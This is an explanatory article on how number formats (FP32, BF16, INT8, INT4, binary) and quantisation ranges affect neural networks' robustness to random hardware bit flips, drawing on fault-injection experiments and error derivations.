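# Lower numerical precision and the robustness of neural networks to hardware noise

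## How networks store numbers and how hardware corrupts them

A neural network computes with a large set of numbers called weights, which are set by training and stored in a computer's memory as bits. The number of bits per weight is the network's precision, or bit width, written B. Thirty-two bits was long the usual choice. Engineers now routinely store finished networks in 16, 8 or 4 bits per weight, and some networks use a single bit, because using fewer bits saves memory and energy and often makes the network run faster. Converting weights from a finer format to a coarser one is called quantisation. According to Ichikawa, Kimura and colleagues (2026) in *OneComp*, the weights of a 70-billion-parameter language model take up about 140 GB at 16 bits per weight and 35 GB at 4.

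Memory faults occasionally turn a stored 0 into a 1, or a 1 into a 0, and the network goes on computing with the wrong number. A network with fewer bits per weight might tolerate such faults better, because a 4-bit number has an eighth as many bits to flip as a 32-bit one. *From Arithmetic to Logic* (Bacellar, Chemudupati and colleagues, 2026) reports that a growing body of experiments has overturned an older intuition from information theory, which held that 32-bit numbers were the most robust because of their wide range and redundancy. But the number of bits may not be what matters. A second view is that robustness depends on the range of values a format can express and the way its bits encode them, and a third is that compression makes each remaining fault more harmful. All three views depend on how one flipped bit changes a weight.

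### One weight in six formats

A floating-point format stores a weight of 0.05 in a binary version of scientific notation, as 1.6 × 2⁻⁵, and splits the bits into three fields. One bit holds the sign. The exponent field holds the power of two, here −5, plus a constant that keeps the stored value from being negative (127 in the 32-bit format, 15 in the most common 16-bit one). The mantissa field holds only the digits after the leading 1, here .6, because the leading 1 is always present and doesn't need to be stored.

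FP32, the 32-bit format, has 8 exponent bits and 23 mantissa bits. FP16 has 5 and 10, and its largest finite value is 65,504. BF16, which Google developed for its own AI chips, also has 16 bits, but uses 8 for the exponent and 7 for the mantissa. It is in effect the top half of an FP32 number. It covers the same range, up to about 3.4 × 10³⁸, but with only two or three significant decimal digits. Hugging Face's *Quantization concepts* describes two 8-bit floats, one with 4 exponent bits and 3 mantissa bits, the other with 5 and 2.

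Integer formats have no exponent, and their values are evenly spaced. INT8 holds the whole numbers from −128 to 127 and INT4 those from −8 to 7. Neither is any use for weights as they stand, since most weights, as *any4* (2025) notes, lie between −0.01 and 0.01. So the quantiser stretches the weights onto the integer grid, and two shared numbers convert them back. The scale s is the distance between neighbouring grid points, and the zero-point z is the integer that stands for zero. A stored integer q then represents the weight

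w ≈ s × (q − z).

Suppose the weights in some group run from −0.15 to 0.30. Four bits give sixteen codes, 0 to 15, so s is 0.45 / 15 = 0.03, and z is 5. The weight 0.05 gets code 7 and comes back as 0.03 × (7 − 5) = 0.06. For weights inside the range, the rounding error is at most half a step, s/2.

When the weights are spread evenly around zero, engineers usually drop the zero-point and use signed integers over a range from −R to R, with scale s = R / (2ᴮ⁻¹ − 1). Signed integers normally use two's complement, in which the top bit has a negative place value (−128 in INT8, −8 in INT4) and every other bit has a positive one.

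The number of weights that share a scale is a separate choice. A whole layer can share one, but groups of 128 are common in language models because a scale can fit the range of a small group more closely. The shared numbers also take up memory. *BitShare* (2026) counts a 16-bit scale and a 4-bit zero-point for each group of 128 4-bit weights, which brings storage to about 4.16 bits per weight. Recent 4-bit floating-point formats also share scales. *Shifter Quantization* (2026) lists MXFP4, which has one scale for every 32 values, and NVFP4, which has one for every 16 plus a global scale.

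Binary networks have the lowest precision, since each weight takes one of two values. One bit records which value a weight has, and a shared scale sets the magnitude of both.

### What a single flip does

The table shows the weight 0.05 in each of the six formats. The integer rows assume a range of −0.2 to 0.2, and the one-bit row assumes permitted values of −0.06 and 0.06. "Top bit" means the top exponent bit in the floating-point rows and the most significant bit in the integer rows.

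| Format | Stored bits | Value read back | After a flip of the lowest bit | After a flip of the top bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 0 01111010 10011001100110011001101 | 0.0500000007 | 0.0499999970 | 1.7 × 10³⁷ |
| FP16 | 0 01010 1001100110 | 0.04999 | 0.05002 | 3,276 |
| BF16 | 0 01111010 1001101 | 0.05005 | 0.04980 | 1.7 × 10³⁷ |
| INT8 | 00100000 | 0.0504 | 0.0520 | −0.1512 |
| INT4 | 0010 | 0.0571 | 0.0857 | −0.1714 |
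| One bit | 1 | 0.06 | −0.06 | −0.06 |

In the integer formats, flipping a given bit adds or subtracts a fixed amount. The top bit of INT8 is worth 128 steps of about 0.0016, and the top bit of INT4 is worth 8 steps of about 0.029, so the worst flip moves the weight by close to R (0.20 in INT8 and 0.23 in INT4). *Random and Adversarial Bit Error Robustness* (Stutz, Chandramoorthy and colleagues, 2021) states the general rule that flipping the most significant bit shifts the weight by half the full range, and flipping the least significant bit shifts it by one step. The zero-point version behaves similarly. In the earlier example, code 7 is 0111 in binary, and flipping its top bit gives 15, which reads back as 0.30, the upper edge of the range.

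Flipping an exponent bit instead multiplies or divides the number, by a factor of 2¹⁶ for the top exponent bit of FP16 and 2¹²⁸ for that of FP32 or BF16. Flipping the top bit nearly always makes a weight larger in size, because that bit is 0 in every number smaller than 2 in size, and weights are rarely larger than that. If the weight is between 1 and 2 in size, the flip produces infinity or "not a number", either of which can spread through later calculations. Flips in the other bits usually change a weight far less. Of the 32 possible single flips in the FP32 code for 0.05, 31 leave the weight between −0.05 and 0.8. Five of the eight exponent flips shrink it towards zero, which a network can often tolerate.

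This matches the ranking in Gao, Hua and Chen (2026), in *V-ABFT*, who call exponent flips catastrophic, sign flips moderate and mantissa flips minor. Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, found a similar pattern in a whole network when they flipped bits in the intermediate results of Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft language model running in FP16. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the model scored 62.79% when the flip hit the top exponent bit and at least 80.46% when it hit any other bit. *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* (2026), which studied faults in individual GPU instructions, injected 500 faults at each bit position and also found low-order flips almost harmless. The most sensitive positions were bits 30 and 31, which hold an FP32 number's top exponent bit and sign, respectively.

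### Where the noise comes from

The best-known cause of corrupted bits is radiation. An alpha particle or a particle produced by cosmic rays passes through the silicon and frees enough charge to change a stored bit. Engineers call this a soft error because it doesn't damage the hardware and rewriting the data corrects it. A strike on an arithmetic circuit spoils only one result, while a strike on a memory cell leaves a wrong weight that every later calculation uses until something writes the correct value back. Huang and colleagues call the first a computation fault and the second a memory fault.

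Low voltage produces a very different pattern of errors. Designers want to reduce a chip's supply voltage because its switching power falls with the square of the voltage. Below a certain minimum, though, some memory cells no longer hold their bits reliably, and which cells fail depends on small manufacturing variations. Stutz and colleagues, using measurements of 32 on-chip memory arrays, describe an error rate that grows exponentially as the voltage drops. These faults persist, and a cell that fails at one voltage will probably fail at every lower one too. Another chip of the same design will have its weak cells in different places.

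Ageing also flips bits. *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors* (Wen, Ma and colleagues, 2026) lists ageing with radiation and voltage noise as a cause of soft errors. The term fits ageing less well, because a worn cell can fail repeatedly or stick permanently at one value, and rewriting it then doesn't fix the fault.

People can also flip bits on purpose. In a technique called Rowhammer, a program reads one row of memory so often that cells in neighbouring rows leak charge and change value. An attacker who controls the power supply can also flip bits by lowering the voltage. The result is the same as an accidental flip, except that the attacker may be able to choose which bits change.

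Analog chips instead hold a weight as a physical quantity, such as an electrical conductance, and noise changes every value slightly rather than flipping a few bits.

### Rates, codes and experiments

The usual measure of digital noise is the bit error rate, the probability p that any one stored bit has flipped. In the simplest model, every bit flips independently with the same probability, so a network of N weights with B bits each has on average N × B × p wrong bits. Using fewer bits per weight therefore reduces the expected number of errors. At p = 1%, a 32-bit weight has a 27.5% chance of containing at least one flip, and a 4-bit weight has a 3.9% chance. Bacellar and colleagues base their mathematics on this model and call it a first-order abstraction. Real flips are not always independent, because faults can arrive in bursts or corrupt a whole line of memory at once.

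Realistic values of p span seven orders of magnitude. Wen and colleagues collected typical figures: 10⁻¹² to 10⁻¹¹ for the error-protected main memory of data centres, 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻⁸ for on-chip memory at normal voltage, 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ for on-chip memory at reduced voltage, and 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ for systems exposed to radiation. At the data-centre rates, the 70-billion-parameter model would average 1 to 11 wrong bits in its 16-bit version and 0.3 to 3 in its 4-bit version.

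Stutz and colleagues treat p = 1% as a realistic target for low-voltage chips, since a network that tolerates it would let the designer cut the energy of memory access by roughly 30%. That is 100,000 times the highest rate that Wen and colleagues give for reduced voltage. The two figures need not conflict, because errors grow exponentially as voltage falls, so a modest further drop can raise the rate by several powers of ten, and the 1% figure describes a chip deliberately run far below its safe minimum voltage. Still, we can infer little about a data centre from a result obtained at p = 1%, or vice versa.

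The standard hardware defence is the error-correcting code. The memory stores each word of data, typically 64 bits, with a few check bits, typically 8. Each check bit is computed from a different, overlapping selection of the data bits. When the word is read, the circuit recomputes the check bits and compares them with the stored ones. If one bit has flipped, the pattern of mismatches identifies it and the circuit flips it back. If two bits have flipped, the common version of the code can detect the error but not correct it, so it is poorly suited to error rates near 1%. Huang and colleagues also point out that some GPUs and some on-chip memories lack full protection.

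Researchers usually study the effects of uncorrected flips through fault injection, which means flipping bits on purpose, most often in software. Wen and colleagues built a tool that makes a mask with one entry for every bit of every weight. It marks entries at random, either at a chosen error rate or up to a chosen number of flips, then inverts the marked bits and runs the network. Because a single draw may hit or miss an important bit by chance, they repeat each setting ten times and average the results.

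Clean accuracy is the score on a test with no faults present, and accuracy under faults is the score on the same test after the injection. Huang and colleagues found that Phi-3.5-mini correctly answered 85.20% of the questions in ARC, a multiple-choice science test, without faults, and 81.76% when one bit flipped in the computation of its first answer token. Both numbers matter because a network that is already close to guessing has little accuracy left to lose. In the same study, flips hardly changed the average score of the three main models on XCOPA, a two-choice test in less common languages, but that average was only 55.72% without faults, so the small change isn't evidence of robustness.

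Bit flips differ from the error that quantisation introduces. Rounding 0.05 to 0.0571 in INT4 produces the same error every time the trained network runs, so the clean accuracy already includes its effect. A flip is random, so its effect can't be checked in advance in the same way, and it can be far larger. Rounding moves an INT8 weight by at most half a step, while flipping its top bit moves it by 128 steps, 256 times the largest rounding error. Flipping the lowest bit moves it by only one step. Stutz and colleagues compared the two kinds of error across a whole 8-bit image classifier, using the ratio of signal to noise. With rounding alone, the ratio was about 33.6 decibels, meaning the weights had roughly 2,300 times the power of the error. With random flips at p = 1%, it fell to −0.65 decibels, meaning the error was slightly stronger than the weights.

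## The view that fewer bits make a network more robust

Lower precision reduces the number of bits a network stores, and Gracia-Morán, Ruiz and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dependability analysis of neural networks implemented in Arduino* that a smaller network gives faults less memory to hit. According to *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (2026), engineers also widely believe that quantisation limits the harm from each random flip, because a low-precision weight can't change as much.

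Bacellar and colleagues give the most complete version of this view in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, with a derivation for each number format and a set of experiments. A decade earlier, a group at IBM had found that training a network to work with binary weights protects it against other kinds of damage.

### Training with binary weights

Reducing a trained network's weights to two values usually harms its performance, so researchers use two-valued weights during training. The training program keeps a high-precision copy of every weight. At each step, it runs the network with two-valued versions of the weights, calculates how the weights should change, and applies the changes to the high-precision copy.

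In *Deep neural networks are robust to weight binarization and other non-linear distortions*, Merolla, Appuswamy and colleagues (2016) trained image classifiers this way and then distorted their weights. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, one network misclassified 9.95% of the test images with its binary weights. It did nearly as well with the high-precision copies, misclassifying 10.64%, even though the two sets of weights differed noticeably in every layer.

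Another network learned under random binarisation, in which chance decided the sign of each weight at every step, with odds that depended on the weight's value. Its error was 8.12% with undistorted weights. When Merolla and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.55 times the largest weight in each layer, the error rose only to 11%. They converted this noise level into an effective precision:

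½ log₂(1 + Q_w / Q_n),

where Q_w and Q_n are the mean squares of the weights and the noise. The result was 0.68 bits per weight, which means that the weights had only about 1.6 times the power of the noise. A conventionally trained network with an undistorted error of 10.4% was much more sensitive. Merolla and colleagues suggested that designers could build such networks from noisy devices.

Their explanation is that random binarisation gives the training algorithm a slightly different network at every step. The algorithm can't rely on exact weight values, so it finds weights that still work when changed slightly.

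This evidence is more about training than about storage. Merolla and colleagues added the noise to the high-precision weights, so the network's robustness did not come from having fewer bits in memory. They also recomputed the batch-normalisation parameters, which rescale each layer's outputs, after every distortion, whereas a chip in the field gets no such readjustment when a bit flips. Training could have some of this effect without binary weights. In one network they only clipped the weights to a fixed interval during training, and binarising the weights afterwards raised the error from 9.97% to 11.32%, compared with a rise from 11.35% to 14.92% without clipping.

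The difference was larger on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Here an error meant that the right category was not among the network's five best guesses. The clipped network had an error rate of 35% at high precision and 40.5% with binary weights. The unclipped network had an error rate of 28.1% at high precision but did far worse after quantisation. Clipping therefore lowered clean accuracy by about seven points, at least early in training, when they made the comparison.

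### The expected error in each format

Other researchers have attributed the robustness of quantised networks to flat minima, where training ends in a region in which small changes to the weights hardly affect performance. The flatness of a minimum depends on the particular trained network and its data. Bacellar and colleagues wanted a result about a number format that would hold whatever the network had learned.

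They consider one neuron, which multiplies each input xᵢ by a weight wᵢ and adds up the products to get y. Random flips change the weights, and the neuron produces y′ instead. The quantity of interest is the expected squared error, which splits into the variance of y′ and the square of its average shift:

E[(y′ − y)²] = Var(y′) + (E[y′] − y)².

In a B-bit integer, flipping bit k changes the weight by 2ᵏ steps. Since the flip happens with probability p, this bit contributes p(1 − p) × 4ᵏ to the variance of the weight. The contributions of all B bits add up to p(1 − p) times 1 + 4 + 16 + … + 4ᴮ⁻¹, and that series equals (4ᴮ − 1)/3. Summing over the inputs gives

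E[(y′ − y)²] = p(1 − p) × (4ᴮ − 1)/3 × ‖x‖² + p² × (Σ xᵢ(1 + 2wᵢ))²,

where ‖x‖² is the sum of the squared inputs. The last term appears because flips don't cancel out on average. A stored 1 can only become a 0, and a 0 only a 1, so flips tend to pull large weights back towards the middle of the range. At low error rates this term is usually small, because it contains p².

Flipping bit j of a floating-point weight's exponent multiplies or divides the weight by 2 to the power 2ʲ. For the eight exponent bits of FP32, the factors are 2, 4, 16, 256, 65,536, 2³², 2⁶⁴ and 2¹²⁸. In the worst case, the expected squared error grows as 2 to the power 2ᴱ, where E is the number of exponent bits. This term is about 4 billion for FP16 and 10⁷⁷ for FP32. The calculation leaves out some of the worst outcomes, which are flips that produce infinity or "not a number".

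These averages predict accuracy poorly. Even at p = 10⁻¹², the FP32 weight of 0.05 has an expected squared error above 10⁶², although its top exponent bit almost never flips. Accuracy depends on how likely such a flip is somewhere in the network, and larger networks have more exponent bits that could flip. *RangeGuard* (2026) injected random errors into BF16 networks one bit position at a time and found that the top exponent bit was the most vulnerable. In a Llama 3.2 language model, which has at least a billion weights, flips in other exponent bits also caused severe losses at a bit error rate of only 10⁻⁸.

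Binary networks are the limiting case. With weights of −1 and +1, every flip changes a weight by exactly 2, and the formula becomes

E[(y′ − y)²] = 4p(1 − p) × ‖x‖² + 4p² × (Σ xᵢwᵢ)².

The sum in the last term is y, because flips shrink the average output to (1 − 2p)y. In the final layer this shrinks every class's score by the same proportion, 2% at p = 1%, so only the random scatter in the first term can change which class scores highest.

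The next table compares the formats by the factor that multiplies p(1 − p)‖x‖². Changes are in grid steps for the integer formats and on the −1 to +1 scale for the binary network.

| Format | Largest change from one flip | Factor in the variance term |
|---|---|---|
| INT8 | 128 | 21,845 |
| INT4 | 8 | 85 |
| INT2 | 2 | 5 |
| Binary | 2 | 4 |

Each bit removed from an integer cuts the factor to roughly a quarter, but this comparison does not hold the range fixed, as a quantiser normally would by stretching the smaller grid over the same weights. Going from two bits to one changes little, but the binary format guarantees that no flip is worse than any other.

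Bacellar and colleagues rank binary weights as the most resilient, followed by pure integers, then integers with a shared scale and zero-point, and finally floating-point numbers. They place shared-scale integers below pure ones because a bit flip in the scale or zero-point, though rare, distorts a whole layer.

### Tests on small networks

The experiments covered four tasks: recognising handwritten digits (MNIST), recognising clothing (Fashion-MNIST), picking out spoken keywords, and detecting abnormal machine sounds (ToyAdmos). The standard network had one hidden layer of 256 neurons. Bacellar and colleagues stored it in FP32, FP16, FP8, INT8, INT4, INT2 and one-bit form, flipped each stored bit with probability p, and repeated each setting about 100 times. They kept the networks small because so many trials on larger ones would have taken too much computation.

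The accuracy of the FP32 and FP16 networks fell to chance at an error rate of around p = 10⁻⁵. The binary networks kept a usable accuracy up to about p = 10⁻³, where the FP32 and FP16 networks had lost roughly 62 points of accuracy on average.

The sizes of the networks help explain the results. The FP32 network for MNIST has about 203,500 parameters and occupies 795 KiB. At p = 10⁻⁵, an average of 65 bits flip, two of them top exponent bits. The FP16 version has half as many bits but the same number of top exponent bits, so it makes sense that both formats failed at about the same error rate. The binary version occupies 25 KiB, and about 200 of its bits flip at p = 10⁻³. It therefore tolerated more flips in absolute terms, so its smaller size can't be the only reason it is robust.

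The paper shows results for FP8, INT8, INT4 and INT2 only as curves averaged over the tasks. Bacellar and colleagues describe the full set as a strict hierarchy in which lower precision brings higher resilience. They also say that floating-point networks collapsed early while integer and binary ones lasted much longer. If that holds for FP8, it is hard to explain by the number of bits, since FP8 and INT8 networks have the same number.

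None of the integer networks used the pure integers of the theorem, because Bacellar and colleagues found that these gave too low a clean accuracy. They instead tested integers with a scale and zero-point for each layer, which is the format engineers deploy. If the scale and zero-point stay intact, the theorem still applies, with the error multiplied by the square of the scale.

In keyword spotting, the FP32 network was slightly more accurate than the binary one at first, but its accuracy fell much sooner as the error rate rose. Whether lower precision is worthwhile therefore depends on how many faults the designer expects.

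### Width, depth, activation and sparsity

Bacellar and colleagues then changed four other features of the FP32 network one at a time, keeping the precision at 32 bits. All four affected robustness.

Narrower networks did better. At p = 10⁻⁵ on MNIST, a network with 1,024 hidden neurons lost nearly 40 points of accuracy, while one with 64 remained robust. Bacellar and colleagues attribute this to average shifts that grow with the square of the number of inputs to a neuron. A simpler explanation is that the wide network has more flipped bits. It has about 813,000 weights and the narrow one about 51,000, so at this error rate the wide network has an average of eight flipped top exponent bits and the narrow one 0.5. Also, widening the hidden layer increases the number of inputs only for the output neurons, since each hidden neuron still receives the same 784 pixels.

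Deeper networks, with up to six layers, did worse. In the accompanying model, each layer multiplies the squared error from the layer before by λ² and adds an error ν of its own. After L layers the total is

ν × (1 + λ² + λ⁴ + … + λ²⁽ᴸ⁻¹⁾).

This levels off if λ is below 1, grows in proportion to depth if λ equals 1, and grows exponentially if λ is above 1.

The activation function, which turns a neuron's sum into its output, also mattered. Networks with ReLU, the usual choice, failed first. ReLU sets negative sums to zero and passes positive ones through unchanged, so a weight of 10³⁷ can produce a similarly huge output. Networks with step functions lasted longest. A step function has only two possible outputs, which limits the damage from even an unbounded weight, since at worst it switches the neuron to the wrong output.

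In the sparsity test, Bacellar and colleagues removed up to 99% of the connections. To make the comparison fair, they matched the networks by total storage, including the data needed to record which connections remained. Networks with at least 90% of their connections removed consistently outperformed dense ones.

### Networks made of lookup tables

Bacellar and colleagues argue that all these tendencies lead to a network without weights. Each unit of a lookup-table network reads K binary inputs as an address in its table and returns the bit stored there. Because the table has an entry for every input pattern, the unit can represent any yes-or-no function of its inputs. This takes 2ᴷ entries, so a unit with six inputs needs 64 bits.

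The experiments used differentiable weightless networks. During training, an algorithm estimates how changing a table entry would affect the network's errors and adjusts the entries accordingly. The outputs of one layer form the addresses for the next. After the last layer, the network counts the 1s among the units assigned to each class and predicts the class with the highest count.

A flipped entry in a lookup table affects the output only when the corresponding input pattern occurs. If all patterns are equally common, that happens once in 2ᴷ cases for a table with K inputs, or once in 64 for six inputs, but a flipped weight disturbs the neuron's sum whenever the corresponding input isn't zero. Bacellar and colleagues treat this as an exponential reduction in error per fault. At a fixed bit error rate p, larger tables lose this benefit because doubling the number of entries also doubles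 the expected number of flips, so the one entry read in each lookup is still wrong with probability p.

The final count does much to absorb these errors. Suppose that a class would normally receive a share a of its possible votes, and that faults invert each vote with probability p. Its average share becomes

a(1 − p) + (1 − a)p = p + (1 − 2p)a.

Every class gains the same amount p, and the gaps between classes are multiplied by 1 − 2p. The gaps shrink by 20% at p = 0.1 and 40% at p = 0.2, and vanish at p = 0.5. With enough votes, the right class usually stays ahead until the gaps become very small. The calculation describes a single layer. In a deeper network, a wrong output also makes the next layer read from the wrong address.

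In *Dendrite-inspired Computing to Improve Resilience of Neural Networks to Faults* (2023), John, França and colleagues had given a similar explanation for WiSARD, a lookup-table design from the 1980s. They injected temporary and permanent faults into three WiSARD models of 70 to 960 KiB. Accuracy loss was negligible at error rates up to 5%, and the models remained useful at rates up to 20%. The larger models withstood high error rates better, which the researchers attributed to greater redundancy.

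The newer networks did better still. Bacellar and colleagues measured no average loss of accuracy up to p = 10⁻⁴ and almost none at 10⁻³. The loss was about 2% at p = 0.1 and 8% at p = 0.2, and accuracy fell to chance only at p = 0.5, where the stored bits no longer carry any information. They compared these networks with the standard convolutional networks of MLPerf Tiny, a benchmark for very small devices. The FP32, FP16 and FP8 versions of the standard networks were already at chance at p = 0.01, and the binary version reached chance at a slightly higher p.

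Precision can't explain the gap between the binary and lookup-table networks, because both store one-bit parameters. The lookup-table networks were also sparse, shallow and tiny, at about 3 KiB for keyword spotting, compared with 0.4 MiB for the binary network in the tests on small networks. Bacellar and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet shown that such networks can fully replace large convolutional networks or transformers, the design behind today's language models.

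In their experiments, lookup-table networks with two, four or six layers regained much of their accuracy at error rates close to 1, while networks with an odd number of layers tended to give inverted answers. When every stored bit flips, the first layer returns the opposite of its normal output, which sends the second layer to the opposite address. The second layer's table is also inverted, so if opposite addresses normally hold opposite bits, the two inversions cancel out. No working memory has such a high error rate, but the effect supports the account of how faults move through these networks.

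### Larger networks and physical faults

Binary weights can also withstand many errors in networks far larger than these. In *Implementing Binary Transformers with Approximate Memories*, Gao, Yin and colleagues (2026) flipped the one-bit weights of two binary versions of BERT, an older language model from Google. The first judged whether a sentence answered a question, with a clean accuracy of about 91%. When it used 4-bit activations, the numbers that pass between layers, its accuracy began to fall only above p = 5% and was 66% at p = 10%. With 8-bit activations, its accuracy fell faster above p = 2% and was 50%, the same as guessing, at p = 10%.

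The second version judged whether sentences were positive or negative. At p = 10%, it lost 12 points of accuracy with 8-bit activations, 7 with 4-bit and 3.7 with 1-bit. Gao and colleagues conclude that lower-precision activations make the network more dependable, because the same weight error changes its calculations less. But the 1-bit network started from a clean accuracy of 85% and the others from 90%, so the 4-bit network was still slightly more accurate at p = 10%, at about 83% against 81%.

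These networks tolerated an error rate about 50 times higher than the small binary networks of Bacellar and colleagues did, at the same weight precision. Differences in size and training presumably account for much of the gap. Gao and colleagues assumed that the shared scales were free of faults, and they did not run the same test on a higher-precision BERT. Their result therefore shows that binary weights can be very robust, but not how much of that robustness comes from using one bit.

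Comparisons within a single network are more direct. Quantised networks usually keep a few parameters at high precision, such as the biases, which are constants added to the neurons' sums. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* found that in ResNet-18, a common image classifier, one random bit flip among the high-precision parameters lowered accuracy by a median of 75 points, compared with a median of zero for one flip among the quantised parameters. The two groups of parameters have different functions, so number format may not explain the whole difference.

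Gracia-Morán and colleagues tested every possible single bit flip in a very small network (three inputs, five hidden neurons and three outputs) that steers a wheeled robot. Flips changed 6.2% of the outputs in FP32, 10.2% in BF16 and 2.6% in INT8. BF16 did worst because it lacks the mostly harmless low-order bits of FP32. Multiplying each percentage by the number of bits per weight compares the formats at the same bit error rate. The results are 2.0 for FP32, 1.6 for BF16 and 0.2 for INT8, so by this measure BF16 is slightly more robust than FP32, and INT8 is much more robust than both. However, the measure ignores the size of the changes, which were more often large in INT8. For flips in the first layer, 75% of the changed outputs in INT8 moved by more than 5%, compared with 13% in FP32.

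All these experiments flipped bits in software or by directly changing stored values. In *The Weight of a Bit*, Breier, Kučerák and Hou (2026) instead corrupted a physical memory chip with an electromagnetic pulse. They loaded 4 MB of a network's weights onto the chip, fired one pulse, read the weights back and ran the damaged network on a separate GPU. They did this for 352 pieces of four ImageNet classifiers in FP32, FP16, INT8 and INT4. The pulse corrupted 6% to 7.5% of the bits in every format, in a regular pattern that recurred across days, so the flips were far from independent.

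The accuracy of the floating-point networks nearly always fell to chance. In FP32, an average of 1.27% of the weights in each damaged piece became "not a number". The integer networks often kept some of their accuracy. In the best case, VGG-11, the largest network, scored 68.1% in INT8 after a pulse damaged its middle layers, compared with 68.2% without faults. Damage to the first layers made the networks useless in every format.

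Breier and colleagues also describe a radiation experiment from 2020, in which a binary network was 39% less sensitive to faults than a 32-bit one. The faults that did affect it were about 12% more likely to change the answer.

Breier and colleagues' own results do not favour the lowest precision. After damage to the last layers, VGG-11 scored 54.1% in INT8 but only 20.2% in INT4, and ResNet-50 scored 49.1% in INT8 and 22.2% in INT4. The comparison is not quite fair to INT4, because 4 MB holds twice as many 4-bit weights as 8-bit ones, so each pulse damaged a larger share of the network. Still, they recommend INT8, and attribute the advantage of integers over floating-point numbers to the formats' range and encoding, not just the number of bits.

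## The view that range and encoding matter, not the number of bits

Experiments on similar networks have produced very different estimates of how many bit errors a network can tolerate. Huang, Xue and colleagues (2022), in *Statistical Modeling of Soft Error Influence on Neural Networks*, cite one study in which accuracy dropped sharply at a bit error rate of 10⁻⁷ and another in which it started to fall only above 10⁻⁵. They accept both results and attribute the gap mainly to differences in how the two studies quantised their networks.

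If quantisation settings can change the tolerable error rate a hundredfold, a comparison between, say, a 32-bit floating-point network and a 4-bit integer one is hard to interpret. The integer network has fewer bits, but it also has a narrower range and a different encoding. On this view, the range and encoding produce nearly all of the robustness, rather than the number of bits.

### Damage at a fixed range

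Suppose that B-bit integers cover a fixed range from −R to R. The range contains 2ᴮ steps, so each step is 2R/2ᴮ wide. Flipping bit k moves a weight by 2ᵏ steps, and every bit flips with probability p. At low error rates, the expected squared change in the weight is

p × (2R/2ᴮ)² × (1 + 4 + 16 + … + 4ᴮ⁻¹) = (4/3) × pR² × (1 − 4⁻ᴮ).

This comes to 1.333pR² at 8 bits and 1.328pR² at 4, so precision makes almost no difference.

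The formula is consistent with the integer theorem of Bacellar and colleagues, which measures damage in grid steps. If the range stays the same, removing a bit doubles the width of each step. The resulting fourfold increase in squared damage cancels the gain in their theorem.

Counting flips gives the same answer. A 4-bit weight has half as many flips as an 8-bit weight, but the mean squared damage per flip is R²/3 instead of R²/6, because quantisation removes the lowest bits, which do the least harm. In an 8-bit weight, the top bit accounts for 75% of the expected squared damage, the next bit for 19%, and the four lowest bits combined for 0.4%.

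The cancellation is less exact in real quantisers. The usual scale, R / (2ᴮ⁻¹ − 1), makes each step a little wider than 2R/2ᴮ, and the difference grows as the number of codes falls. The factor in front of pR² is then 1.35 at 8 bits, 1.73 at 4 and 2.33 at 3, so lower precision is somewhat worse.

Huang and colleagues derived the same cancellation for INT8 and INT16. One random flip causes a root-mean-square change of R/√6 in INT8 and R/√12 in INT16. The INT16 network has twice as many flips, but the total error is the same because the mean squares of independent errors add.

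They checked this on two image classifiers, VGGNet-11 and ResNet-18, at p = 10⁻⁶. They measured the root-mean-square error in a layer's outputs, divided by the normal spread of those outputs. With the same range, this ratio was about the same in INT8 and INT16, and it grew almost in proportion as the range widened. Clean accuracy hardly changed over a wide span of ranges, so a designer could often narrow the range without losing accuracy.

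The ratio is useful because the signal and the error pass through the same weights and tend to grow or shrink together from layer to layer. For a network that chooses between two classes, Huang and colleagues estimate the accuracy as

½ + ½ erf(1/r),

where r is the ratio at the output and erf is the error function from statistics. Halving the range halves r. If r falls from 1 to 0.5, the accuracy rises from 92% to 99.8%. The comparison of precisions stopped at 8 bits, however, and much of the interest in low precision concerns 4 bits or fewer.

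### Fitting the range to the weights

The range matters because most weights are much smaller than the largest one. If the weights follow a normal distribution around zero with standard deviation σ, a quantiser might use a range of ±4σ, which covers all but about one weight in 16,000. It might instead use a narrower range of ±2σ and move the 4.6% of weights outside it to its edges. A binary network would do best with values of about ±0.8σ, which matches the average absolute value of the weights. The last column of the table divides the expected damage by the mean square of the stored weights.

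| Storage | Flips per weight | Mean squared damage per flip | Expected squared damage per weight | Damage relative to the stored weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 bits, range 4σ | 8p | 2.7σ² | 21pσ² | 21p |
| 4 bits, range 4σ | 4p | 5.3σ² | 21pσ² | 21p |
| 8 bits, range 2σ | 8p | 0.7σ² | 5.3pσ² | 6p |
| 4 bits, range 2σ | 4p | 1.3σ² | 5.3pσ² | 6p |
| Binary, ±0.8σ | p | 2.5σ² | 2.5pσ² | 4p |

Halving the range cuts the damage to a quarter, while halving the number of bits leaves it unchanged. A 4-bit network with a range of 2σ would therefore suffer a quarter of the damage of an 8-bit network with a range of 4σ, and someone comparing the two might wrongly attribute the difference to the lower precision.

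The binary network does best, but its lead in absolute damage comes partly from its smaller weights. Their mean square is only 0.64σ², so the signal is also weaker. When damage is measured relative to the signal, the binary network's advantage over 4 bits with a range of 2σ shrinks from a factor of about 2.1 to about 1.4.

The figure of 4p holds at every precision, including one bit, if the weights are spread evenly over the whole range. Their mean square is then (R²/3) × (1 − 4⁻ᴮ), and dividing the expected damage by this gives 4p. On this account, a binary network is robust because its weights fill the range, so none is close enough to zero for a flip to move it by many times its own size.

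Clipping the weights at 2σ to narrow their range adds a permanent error of about 1% of their mean square. Replacing them with two values adds 36%, so binary networks need special training.

### Five ways to store a network in 8 bits

Stutz and colleagues measured how much these choices affect accuracy. They trained a network of 5.5 million weights on CIFAR-10 with five versions of an 8-bit quantiser, then flipped each bit of the weights with a probability of 0.5%. All five networks had the same number of bits, and an average of about 220,000 flipped in each. Random guessing gives an error of 90%.

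| 8-bit quantiser | Clean error | Error at p = 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| One range for the whole network | 4.63% | 90.71% |
| A separate range for each layer | 4.36% | 24.76% |
| Range fitted to each layer's smallest and largest weights | 4.36% | 40.78% |
| The same range, with unsigned integers | 4.42% | 17.00% |
| The same, with rounding to the nearest integer | 4.32% | 11.28% |

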